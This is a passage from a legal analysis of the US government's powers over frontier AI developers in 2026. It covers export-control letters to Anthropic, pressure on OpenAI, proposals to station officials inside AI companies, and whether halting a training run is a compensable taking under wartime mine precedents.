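- The danger was of the type that the regulation it cited covers.
- The models were technology that the statute it cited lets it control.
- Letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

Commerce's power to write to one company is the most secure of these. Export rules normally apply to everyone who ships a listed item, but the department can also send one company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a specified export. Congress approved these individual notices in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They take effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, though Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic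 "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The regulation Lutnick cited was a poor match for a ban this wide. Section 744.22 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations concerns military-intelligence agencies in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that those agencies will use or obtain an item. Yet the letter required Anthropic to have a licence to serve a nurse in Toronto as well as an intelligence officer in Beijing.

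Commerce's best answer is that someone in a friendly country can pass technology on. Semafor had reported that officials were worried about Mythos partners with links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Lutnick also mentions "diversion risks" in his second letter. That risk would justify controls on some Mythos partners, but it hardly explains a ban on every foreign customer of Fable.

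Lutnick also cited section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, the part of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It applies to technology the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. The office of Representative Sam Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, in which he and three colleagues from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed that process. If it hadn't, the company could invoke Justice Clark's rule from the steel case, that the executive must use the procedure Congress has set. Commerce could then fall back on the military-intelligence regulation, which requires no such process.

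### Is using a model an export?

The hardest question for Commerce is whether anything left the country. Sending an item abroad is plainly an export. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export. For legal purposes, an engineer who shows a controlled design to a French colleague in Seattle has exported it to France.

Claude's customers receive answers, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers which of these Commerce might have meant to control. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them. A dangerous answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as hacking software.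 To justify banning all answers, Commerce would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, a point the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein thinks it far from clear that remote use is an export, but he finds the legal framework plausible on its face.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical and calls it a considerable stretch to treat a model's reply as a release of the model. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument.

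Commerce could reply that a rival can use a model's answers to copy it. In distillation, a company collects huge numbers of another model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to the source code that the programmers wrote, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The comparison is good but not conclusive, because Commerce excluded object code explicitly and has written no rule about a model's answers.

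Anthropic's lawyers could also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Its passage is some evidence that many members thought existing law fell short. An exemption for software that is already widely available would help Anthropic less, because a company that insists it never released its model can't easily argue that the public already has it. The lawyers could raise free-speech objections as well.

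Rozenshtein is right about the method, and the *Harvard Law Review* view is right about how far Commerce took it. A court would very probably accept that the department may write to a single company, and it could well uphold the restriction on foreign employees who handle the weights. The ban on ordinary foreign customers, which took the product down, had the weakest legal support. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the legally strongest part of the Mythos restriction, which covered Anthropic's own staff, while foreign customers of Fable stayed cut off.

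### Closing a product without touching it

The government forbade Anthropic to serve foreign customers, but it did not take the company's servers, copy its weights or send anyone to run it. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including the Americans Lutnick's order did not cover. If it had kept serving everyone while knowing that many were foreign, it would have risked prosecution under the 2018 Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

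This result depended on Anthropic's lack of routine identity checks, which the company could add. An AI company that checked its customers' identities, as banks do, could have obeyed the letter and kept its American customers. Every developer now has a reason to build such a system, so the next letter of this type might cut off much less access than the first one did.

Truman needed possession of the mills because he wanted them to keep running, but an administration that wants a company to stop providing a product needs only a credible penalty for continuing. The 2018 Act gave Lutnick that penalty and a claim to congressional authorization, which is Jackson's first category. Inherent presidential power would have given him neither.

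Relying on a statute also limits what the government can claim. Congress gave Commerce power over exports, and if remote use isn't an export, the department acted outside that power. Government lawyers could then argue that the case belongs in Jackson's middle category because Congress has never considered remote access to AI models. The company would answer that Congress had considered export controls in great detail and set their limits.

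### When a request is really an order

A president doesn't need a statute to ask a company for a favour. If OpenAI was free to refuse the GPT-5.6 request, the request wasn't a command, so the 1952 rule doesn't apply. Otherwise, the president needed the same authority as for a written order.

The Supreme Court has dealt with this problem mainly in free-speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it disliked and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask how they had responded. The Court treated these requests as censorship.

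In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it. The Supreme Court considered her tone, her power over the insurers, whether they felt threatened, and whether she had mentioned bad consequences. A judge deciding whether a president had exceeded his powers wouldn't have to use the same test, but it is the obvious one to start with.

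If the account of the 90-minute deadline is accurate, the government's first approach to Anthropic came very close to an order. The officials wanted a specific action by a specific time, had a licensing power they could threaten to use, and used it the same day. Sacks's account, as Rozenshtein reports it, supports the same conclusion. In it, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

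OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Axios reported that Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 June, while his letter to Anthropic was still in force. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default".

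On the other hand, OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had begun working with them before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI said it was cooperating because that was the quickest way to a broad release, which came about two weeks later. Nobody has produced evidence of an explicit threat. On the public record, a court would probably hesitate to call the request an order, but testimony about the conversation between Lutnick and Altman could change that.

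Officials' own descriptions don't settle the matter. On 30 June Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A week later a source said the government had given GPT-5.6 a green light. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official's objection: "No such permission is required or granted". The officials' statements can both be true, since Fable 5 needed a licence and GPT-5.6 did not. But OpenAI's executives had just seen the government move from a request to a licence requirement for Anthropic in an afternoon.

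If OpenAI had refused, it would most likely have received a letter like Anthropic's. Officials may usually warn people that they intend to use a power they really have, as when a tax inspector asks for documents before demanding them. But Commerce's power over ordinary customers was doubtful. A company that agrees to a request gives no court the chance to rule on that power, so the government can get more out of a doubtful power by asking than by ordering.

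### Choosing the customers

In July the government reportedly moved from timing releases to choosing who gets early access. CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported on 17 July that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partners in their restricted cybersecurity programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises the report. The White House again said that it gives no approvals and that companies take part voluntarily.

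The order of 2 June referred to companies and officials collaborating to select partners. Such collaboration becomes approval if a company can't go ahead when officials say no, and the public record doesn't show what would happen in that case. Anthropic's announcement suggests that the government had real influence. After the export controls ended, the company was still coordinating with officials on which further partners could use Mythos.

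The administration completed its review framework in early August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) describes its reported terms in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and during that time the company's own employees would have only limited access to it. If that is accurate, a participating company gives up more than order B would take, because order B lets the company use the model internally.

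Staying out carries no stated penalty. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Like Carter's wage standards, this would compel companies much less strongly than a legal duty.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further and calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a harsh critic of Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the framework de facto licensing. They are right that developers have to read every later request in light of the June letter. But their conclusion is partly a prediction, since no developer is publicly known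 to have been punished after refusing to take part. Secrecy also makes the claim hard to check. The Center imagines one political party's national committee receiving a new model before an election while the other does not, and under unpublished rules the excluded party might never find out why.

### What Congress did about dangerous inventions

In the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, Congress explicitly gave the government the power to hold back private inventions. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can inspect the application. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An inventor who wilfully discloses it can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Several thousand of these orders are in force. Like the June letter, a secrecy order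 doesn't give the government possession of anything, but Congress attached conditions that Anthropic didn't get.

| | Secrecy order | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Disclosure of an invention in a patent application | Access to two finished models by foreigners |
| Who decides | The patent office, after a defence agency's finding | The Commerce Secretary |
| How long it lasts | One year in peacetime, renewable | Until further notice |
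| How to get out of it | Appeal to the Commerce Secretary | Apply for a licence or persuade him to withdraw the letter |
| Payment for losses | The inventor can claim it from the agency, then sue | The 2018 Act provides none |

The Act wouldn't support order B directly. It applies to patent applications, and AI companies generally protect their weights by keeping them secret. A patent applicant is also asking the government for something valuable, unlike a company that releases a model.

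Government lawyers could still cite the Act as evidence that holding back a private invention is a familiar and limited practice. The company's lawyers would reply that Congress had to pass a statute to allow it, and chose to pay for the damage. The reply is stronger, at least against a president who claims inherent power to hold back a model. It has less force against Commerce, which can cite its own statute. The comparison is most useful to Congress, which could copy the time limit, the appeal and the compensation into a law on AI releases.

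### Order B under export law

Order B bars release to anyone until officials approve it, and export law supports only part of that ban. Commerce could require a licence before the company sends the weights abroad or gives them to foreign employees. It could also try to stop foreigners from using the model remotely, though it might well lose. The 2018 Act doesn't plainly let it stop a company from serving American citizens and permanent residents in the United States. To block the release completely, a president would therefore need another statute, or would have to hope that the company couldn't separate these customers from its others.

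The argument for a hold is strongest when a company plans to publish the weights for anyone to download, because foreigners would receive the technology itself and nobody could get it back. But the export regulations don't apply to technology that is already public. The company would claim that posting the weights brings them within that exemption, and Commerce would answer that they were still private when its letter arrived. The company might therefore have a better defence under the regulations for publishing the weights than for offering a paid service, which it could switch off at any time.

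### Why a training run is different

Export law hardly applies to a training run that American citizens conduct in an American data centre, because nothing leaves the country and no foreigner receives anything while the run continues. The June letter's coverage of "in-country" transfers doesn't change this, since in the regulations that phrase means a change of user or use inside a foreign country.

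Congress attached the licence requirement to exporting a product, not to making it. A company that needs a licence to sell a machine tool to China can still build the tool in Ohio. The government could argue that the finished model will eventually reach foreigners, but the requirement would still apply only to the export. The 2018 Act also lets Commerce regulate some activities of Americans that aren't exports, if they relate to certain weapons or to foreign military-intelligence services. An ordinary training run supports neither, so the government would need specific evidence to regulate one under that power.

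Real training runs are often less domestic than this. If a company used a data centre abroad, sending it the partly trained weights would be an export. Many engineers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals, and Commerce could require a licence before they work with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could exclude some of the people needed to fix a model's problems. If the run depended on those engineers, the licence rule could stop it almost as effectively as order A. A judge might then ask, as Judge Robinson did about Carter's gasoline fee, whether the order's main effect was on foreign trade. The company could also continue the run by giving the work to citizens and permanent residents.

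## Placing government officials inside the company

Order C, the placement order, would avoid the main weakness of export law, because resident officials with a veto could stop a training run as well as a release. Of the three AI orders, it comes closest to a possessory seizure because it gives the government a continuing share in running the business, while orders A and B each forbid only one thing. Order C would also bring in outsiders, whereas Truman's operating managers were the steel companies' own presidents.

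Outsiders already work inside many private businesses, with powers ranging from reading documents to running the company. Their legal position depends on where those powers came from and who makes the operating decisions.

### Observers the company invites

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

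None of these people is a government official. The companies agreed to their presence and still make every operating decision. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access to their models. It has also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the developer's involvement, which was possible because anyone can download the models' weights. Outsiders can't study an unfinished training run that way, so they need either the company's consent or a legal power to enter.

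### Inspectors the law requires

Congress has given some officials the power to inspect private companies from the inside. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and its rules require the owner to give them free office space and the same access as the plant's regular employees.

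Neither type of inspector runs the business. Bankers decide whom to lend to, and plant staff operate the reactor. If inspectors find something dangerous, their agency can issue an order under its own statute, as the Commission did in March 1987 when it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Inspecting a business and deciding whether to shut it down are therefore mostly separate jobs, which order C would combine.

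A president who sent inspectors into an AI company without its consent would also face the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business refused to let a federal safety inspector into its working areas without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, even though a statute authorised the inspection.

The Court made the warrant fairly easy to get. The agency has to show that it chose the business under a neutral general plan, but it doesn't need evidence that the business broke the law. Such a warrant enforces an inspection power that Congress has already granted, so it wouldn't supply the authority order C lacks. It also permits only a search of limited scope, and a judge probably wouldn't read it as permission to station officials inside the company.

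The Court allows the government to inspect closely regulated industries without a warrant, on the theory that anyone who enters them expects inspectors. It has recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. In 2015 it refused to add hotels. Even in these four, inspections must follow rules that let owners know what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion. AI companies have no comparable history of oversight by statute. If a president could make an industry closely regulated simply by ordering inspections, the warrant rule would no longer protect any business from inspections the president ordered.

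The Defense Production Act might support a milder order. Biden based his reporting rules on the information-gathering power in Title VII, which also allows inspections of premises when they are needed to administer the Act. Officials could plausibly use Title VII to visit a data centre and examine records. But it gives them no veto, and the president would have to connect the visits to some other use of the Act.

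### When a right of entry is a taking

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) creates a separate problem for order C. A California regulation required farms to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this was a physical taking because the farms had lost the right to keep the organisers out, even though they kept their land and the visits were brief and intermittent. Resident officials under order C would be on the company's premises far more often than the organisers were allowed on the farms.

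Chief Justice Roberts wrote that most inspections would not be takings under the ruling, answering the dissenters' worry that every food inspection would become one. The government may require reasonable health and safety inspections in return for a licence or permit. Owners have never had a right to exclude officials making a lawful search, and a single trespass isn't a taking either.

Government lawyers would present the officials in order C as safety inspectors. But AI companies don't need a federal licence to train a model, so the government can't make accepting the officials a condition of having one. If Congress created such a licence, most of the objection to observers would disappear. The government would still have to defend a veto separately, because a veto goes beyond inspection.

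If the forced entry is a taking, Justice Douglas's argument about payment applies more easily to order C than to the other two orders. Critics of order C could cite *Cedar Point* to argue that the order takes property, while critics of order A would first have to show that a pause takes property at all.

### A presidential veto at U.S. Steel

The president can already veto some decisions at one large American company, U.S. Steel. In June 2025 Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy it on the condition that the government receive a "golden share", a single share with special powers. The Spokesman-Review reported that nearly a dozen company actions would need approval from the president or his designee. Nippon wanted these powers to expire after three or four years, but Lutnick insisted that they be permanent. The president can also appoint one director. According to PublicSource, Trump or his designee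 controls the powers while he is president, and under any other president they pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

The legal basis was the president's power to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* explains that Trump's order required a national security agreement with the companies, which created the share. The companies therefore agreed to the veto to complete the purchase. A president couldn't demand the same from an AI company that no foreigner was trying to buy, but he might be able to if a foreign fund wanted a board seat.

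Managers still run U.S. Steel day to day, but the government's veto over closing a plant is close to an order to keep it open. Trump (2025) described the golden share in a November letter as a way to make sure the company "continues operating" its American plants. That September, U.S. Steel had planned to stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, Illinois. It reversed the decision, reportedly after Lutnick told its chief executive that Trump would use the share.

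### Conservators and soldiers

Conservatorship goes further, because an official takes over the company's powers. The best-known example is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that buy home loans from lenders. In July 2008 Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency and let it become their conservator on any of several grounds, including the consent of their boards. The agency became conservator of both on 6 September, during the financial crisis, with the boards' consent. The statute gave it the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. The agency replaced both chief executives and left daily business to new managers who answered to it.

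In 2012 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, agreed to pay nearly all of the companies' future profits to the Treasury, and shareholders sued. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) all nine justices rejected the claim that the agency had exceeded its powers as conservator. The statute let the agency act in its own interests, and so in the public's, and barred courts from interfering when it acted within its powers. The Court also held that the president must be free to dismiss the agency's director. *Collins* shows how much control Congress can authorise, but it does not support a president who acts without such a statute. Congress had also given each company 30 days to challenge the takeover in court.

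The wartime seizures went as far as conservatorship but ended much sooner. In April 1944, soldiers entered the headquarters of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order company. *Executive Order 9438* (Roosevelt, 1944) directed the Secretary of Commerce to operate the company's Chicago facilities, exercise its contractual rights and apply the labour terms it had rejected. When its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to leave his office on 27 April, the attorney general, Francis Biddle, had soldiers carry him out. Most other executives stayed at work. Time reported that one of them tore down a notice forbidding dismissals without government approval, and federal agents handcuffed him and took him to jail.

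The government gave the business back within two weeks. The seizure was unpopular, and Avery could still manage most of the company by telephone (Waxman and Weitzman 2020, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*).

The Army returned in late December and took over facilities in several cities after another strike. This time, according to Time's *The Army's Here Again*, Major General Joseph Byron left Avery at his desk and took the office next door. When the company refused to hand over its books, Byron's officers found them on their own. Avery told reporters, "I am still running this place", but he had no work to do. Byron ran the parts of the business that the Army held.

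Roosevelt relied on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which let him seize plants equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining" of things useful in the war. Biddle had also argued that the president's constitutional powers were enough by themselves. The government asked a federal court in Chicago to confirm the second seizure, and it lost on both arguments. Sullivan (1945), in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, held that a retailer distributes goods rather than producing them, and that a president can't seize a business far from any fighting just because a labour dispute might someday interrupt supplies. That reasoning would weaken the case for placing officials in an AI company because its next model might be dangerous.

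The appeals court reversed, reading "production" to include handling and transporting goods. That was generous to the government, since *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (Evans, 1945) recorded that the company's own factories made less than 2 per cent of what it sold. Waxman and Weitzman note that the majority referred favourably to emergency powers but didn't need to decide on them. The Army left in October 1945, and in November the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's judgment because the dispute was over (*Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc. v. U.S*, 1945), so neither side could claim a binding precedent. Truman's lawyers nevertheless copied much of the constitutional argument almost word for word from the Ward briefs in 1952.

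The seizure achieved little. Avery cancelled the union terms as soon as he got the company back, and the Army said it had lost $1.2 million, of which the company agreed to repay $719,320. A War Department official told Time, "We haven't accomplished a damned thing." Placing officials in a company gives the government control only while they stay, so a president who feared a particular model would have to keep them there or get the company to agree to lasting terms.

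### AIG and control through a loan

The government can also run a company without claiming possession of it. In September 2008, the insurer American International Group (AIG) was days from bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend it $85 billion at 12 per cent interest in return for a 79.9 per cent government stake in the company. AIG's board accepted on 16 September. The government replaced the chief executive, Robert Willumstad, with Edward Liddy.

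It also sent what it called a monitoring team, which grew to hundreds of officials and outside advisers at AIG's expense. Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, told the team's leader, Sarah Dahlgren, "you are going to run it". The next day she told AIG executives that they were going to cooperate. By October she was leading an effort to replace members of the board.

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by the company's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for more than $40 billion. After a 37-day trial, Wheeler (2015), in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, ruled that the Federal Reserve Act let the Federal Reserve lend AIG the money but not demand ownership in return, and that the demand was an illegal exaction. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Revisiting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Takings Lawsuits* quotes a definition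 of that term, under which the government makes a citizen surrender property it has no authority to demand in exchange for something it may lawfully do. Wheeler thought AIG's board had little real choice because the company faced bankruptcy, and he held that the board's acceptance of the terms was no defence in any case.

Wheeler also found that no federal statute let a Reserve Bank take over a private company and run it. Yet he awarded nothing, because the shares would probably have been worthless without the loan.

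The appeals court threw out his ruling on the ownership demand in 2017 without deciding whether the government had acted lawfully. *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost, 2017) held that the alleged injury was to AIG, so the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to sue. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*). During the takeover, an outside lawyer for the New York Fed had written that the government was on thin ice and asked, "who's going to challenge them on this ground?"

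Starr had argued that the government already controlled AIG when it set the terms of the loan. Prost answered that under the corporate law of Delaware, where AIG is incorporated, strong bargaining power isn't control. An outsider has control only if it owes the shareholders a duty of loyalty, as a majority owner does, or directs the company's business. She found too little proof that the government was directing AIG's business when it acquired its stake. Her definition determines who may sue over diluted shares, not how much power a president has, but the distinction between pressure and direction is also useful for order C.

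### Observe, block or direct

Together, these cases support a working test based on what the official can do. An official who can only observe learns what the company is doing and reports it. An official who can block a decision leaves the company to choose something else. An official who can direct the company may replace its decision with the government's.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who made operating decisions? | What could the outsiders do? |
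|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreement | The company | Observe |
| Bank and nuclear inspectors | Statute | The company | Observe, while their agency can block |
| U.S. Steel golden share | Agreement, backed by a power to block the sale | The company, except on listed matters | Block |
| AIG, 2008 | Loan terms that the trial court found partly unlawful | Largely the government, on the trial court's findings | Direct |
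| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Statute | The conservator and its chosen managers | Direct |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944–45 | Disputed statute and claimed inherent power | Army officers, in the second seizure | Direct |

No court has adopted this test, but it describes these arrangements better than a possession test does. Avery lost control of his company even though he kept his office, and the team at AIG never claimed to possess anything.

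The test helps identify the precedents a judge would turn to, but it doesn't decide whether an order is lawful, since even an observer needs consent or legal authority to enter. For an observer, the precedents are *Barlow's* and *Cedar Point*. Like orders A and B, a veto raises the question of whether a president may forbid the activity at all. Once officials can direct the company, a lawyer has very little basis for distinguishing the order from the steel seizure.

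A judge should consider the official's legal powers as well as how he uses them. Sawyer hardly interfered with the steel mills, but the Court still ruled against the order that allowed him to. What the official does matters more when the order denies him any power to direct the company. At AIG, for example, the name "monitoring team" did not accurately describe what Dahlgren's staff did.

A veto differs from an order because it leaves the company free to propose something else. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep a new drug off the market without running the company that makes it. But the agency applies a statute with published standards, and a company can challenge a refusal in court. An official told only to approve or reject models could refuse one because he dislikes the company's chief executive.

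### What order C would give the officials

By its terms, order C lets the officials observe the company's work and block training runs and releases. Their right to enter without the company's consent is doubtful, because no statute clearly allows them to be stationed on the premises. The veto is harder to defend than order A because it amounts to a series of halts and release holds with no end date. If a president couldn't lawfully stop one named run for 90 days, an official acting on the president's authority couldn't lawfully be given the power to stop every run.

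The wording could also turn the veto into a power to direct the company. Order C covers "decisions about training and release", which include decisions to stop a training run, withdraw a model, or train it to refuse military work. An official who could veto these decisions could make the company build and sell something against its will, much as the golden share kept Granite City open. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February shows that this use of the veto is plausible.

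Conditions on approval would have a similar effect. Suppose the officials reject a training run but say they would approve it with different data, a smaller model and a new head of safety. If the company can do nothing else until it agrees, the officials are making its decisions. If every run needed their signature, they could also stop the company's work without putting anything in writing, by not coming to work.

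The president could reduce these problems by limiting the veto to decisions to begin a run or release a model, and by letting the company go ahead unless the officials gave a written reason for a veto within a few days. Order C would then stay in the blocking category and would still need a source of authority. The safest version would have no veto. Officials would observe with the company's agreement or under an inspection statute, and if they found a specific danger, the government would have to ask a judge to stop the run under whatever law allowed it.

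## Whether a halt is a taking that must be paid for

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Under order A, unlike under order C, the government stays out of the building, so the company would have to argue that banning the use of property can amount to taking it. The Supreme Court considered that argument in two 1950s cases about mines during the Second World War.

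### Paying for a coal mine but not for gold mines

On 1 May 1943 Franklin Roosevelt ordered his Secretary of the Interior to take possession of coal mines across the country to prevent a national strike. One of them was the Pewee Coal Company's mine in Tennessee. The government made the mine's managers agree to act as its agents, fly the American flag and put up placards reading "United States Property!". It kept possession until 12 October.

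Pewee lost $36,128.96 in those months and sued for the whole amount. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the government had taken the mine, but they disagreed about how much it owed. Four of them, including Black, Douglas and Jackson, thought that the government should bear the losses of a business it runs, as any other owner would. Another four would have awarded nothing, because Pewee hadn't shown that the seizure cost it anything. Justice Reed had the deciding vote, and Pewee received $2,241.26 for the extra wages the government had made it pay.

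The government seized the same mine three more times, though Pewee's president ran it with very little interference. In *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, the Court of Claims, which then heard most claims for money against the United States, described the government's possession as technical. The court still found a taking each time because of the control the government "exercised or could have exercised". It awarded $4,145.48, again the cost of benefits the government had ordered for the workers.

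The owners of the country's gold mines lost far more and received nothing. In 1942 the copper mines were short of skilled workers, and officials hoped that gold miners would move to them if they lost their jobs. On 8 October the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the war, issued Limitation Order L-208. It classed most gold mines as nonessential and gave their owners a timetable:

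- Immediately, they had to start closing down.
- After 7 days, they could not break new ore or do development work.
- After 60 days, they could not remove ore or do anything else in the mine, except the minimum needed to keep it safe and in repair.

The order exempted small mines and let owners appeal on grounds of hardship. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed it could face a fine or prison. The Board never took possession of the mines or their machinery, although six weeks after the order it began to restrict whom the owners could sell the machinery to. It revoked the order on 30 June 1945, after nearly 33 months.

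The owners sued for compensation and won in the Court of Claims in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956). Judge Littleton found that the closure had achieved almost nothing. Homestake in South Dakota, the largest gold producer in the country, had enough supplies to keep working for the whole period. Of the 51 Homestake workers who took jobs at a molybdenum mine in Colorado, six stayed as long as a year.

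Littleton held that the Board had temporarily taken the owners' right to mine gold. He compared L-208 with two other wartime orders. One had frozen private stocks of raw silk so that only the government and its chosen buyers could have them, and the court had treated that as a taking even while the silk sat in the owners' warehouses. The other had diverted pulpwood from a paper mill, which then had to close. The court had refused to award compensation for the mill's lost business, because the closure was a side effect of sharing out a scarce material. Littleton thought L-208 shared out nothing, since the idle machinery stayed where it was, and that its only purpose was to stop the mining.

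The Supreme Court reversed his decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Burton wrote for the majority that the government owed nothing, because it had not occupied or used the mines and did not need them or their gold. It wanted scarce equipment and workers to go to more important industries. Burton reasoned that the mines would also have closed if the Board had banned only the use of that equipment, so he saw no reason to pay the owners just because the order named the mines directly. He added that temporary economic restrictions were a small burden compared with the other sacrifices of war.

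Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought Burton had decided the case on form. L-208 was the only order of the war that expressly shut down a lawful, productive industry, and the owners lost all profitable use of their mines. The government wanted only for the mines to stand idle and the miners to leave, and it got both. Harlan argued that the government would certainly have owed compensation if it had taken possession of the mines and left them idle itself. He objected to making payment depend on "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag on the mining premises".

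### The unsettled question of who could close a mine

The gold mine owners had also argued that the Board had no power to close their mines, and the lower court's judges disagreed among themselves about this. Littleton accepted that no statute specifically authorised the government to close a business. But Congress had authorised it to take property needed for the war, and he considered the closure an unorthodox way of doing so. His argument works only if the closure was a taking, and the Supreme Court later said it was not.

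Two judges dissented in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*. Chief Judge Jones believed that the president had no constitutional or statutory power to close the mines directly, so the paragraph of L-208 that did so was invalid. He would still have denied the owners compensation, because other paragraphs validly barred them from using scarce materials that the mines needed to run. Judge Laramore also considered the closure unlawful, citing the steel seizure case. He thought the owners should have asked a court in 1942 to block the order. He reasoned that because nobody had authority to close the mines, the closure did not oblige the government to pay.

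The Supreme Court didn't resolve that dispute. In a footnote citing the steel case, Burton observed that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, and he found it unnecessary to go further. He called the order "lawful regulation" of matters essential to the war, and a president's lawyers would quote him to defend a broad reading of the power to allocate materials. But he was thinking of saving scarce equipment and labour, and he didn't address what a president may close on his own authority.

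### What the two mining cases establish

The coal and gold cases are the best authority for treating a halt more lightly than a seizure. Both involved temporary orders affecting mines during the same war. Pewee received compensation even though it kept digging coal under its own president, while the gold mine owners received none even though they had to stop work altogether. The harm to the owners can't explain this difference, so the government's possession of the coal mine must have mattered a great deal.

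Possession may not be the whole explanation, because the government also wanted Pewee's coal but nothing the gold mines produced. The cases could mean that the government must pay for property it uses but not for property it idles. That reading would help a president just as much, since the government doesn't use the company's chips under order A.

Neither case shows that a president may issue a halt order. In *Pewee*, the Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether there had been a taking and whether the record supported the award, not whether the president had the power to seize the mine. In *Central Eureka*, Jones and Laramore both believed that the president had no power to close a mine and that the owners should get nothing. A judge could reach both conclusions about order A.

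A company could also try to distinguish the gold case. L-208 was issued during a world war, applied to an industry, and rested on statutes that gave the president wide control over production. Order A would stop one company in peacetime while its rivals carried on. Harlan thought compensation was more appropriate when the government singled out a small category of businesses, and order A would single out just one business.

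The government would answer that a 90-day pause is much shorter than the 33-month mine closure, and that it has a better reason for a halt than it had in 1942, since gold mining endangered nobody. Even Littleton, who ruled for the mine owners, accepted that the government need not pay when, in wartime, it stops a use of property that clearly endangers the public. If officials have good evidence that a training run is dangerous, they can make a similar argument, though the lack of a war weakens it and the company would dispute the danger.

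### The modern tests

Courts now divide takings into two groups. If the government physically takes or occupies property, it must pay, however small the loss. If it restricts what owners may do with their property, courts weigh the circumstances, and owners usually lose.

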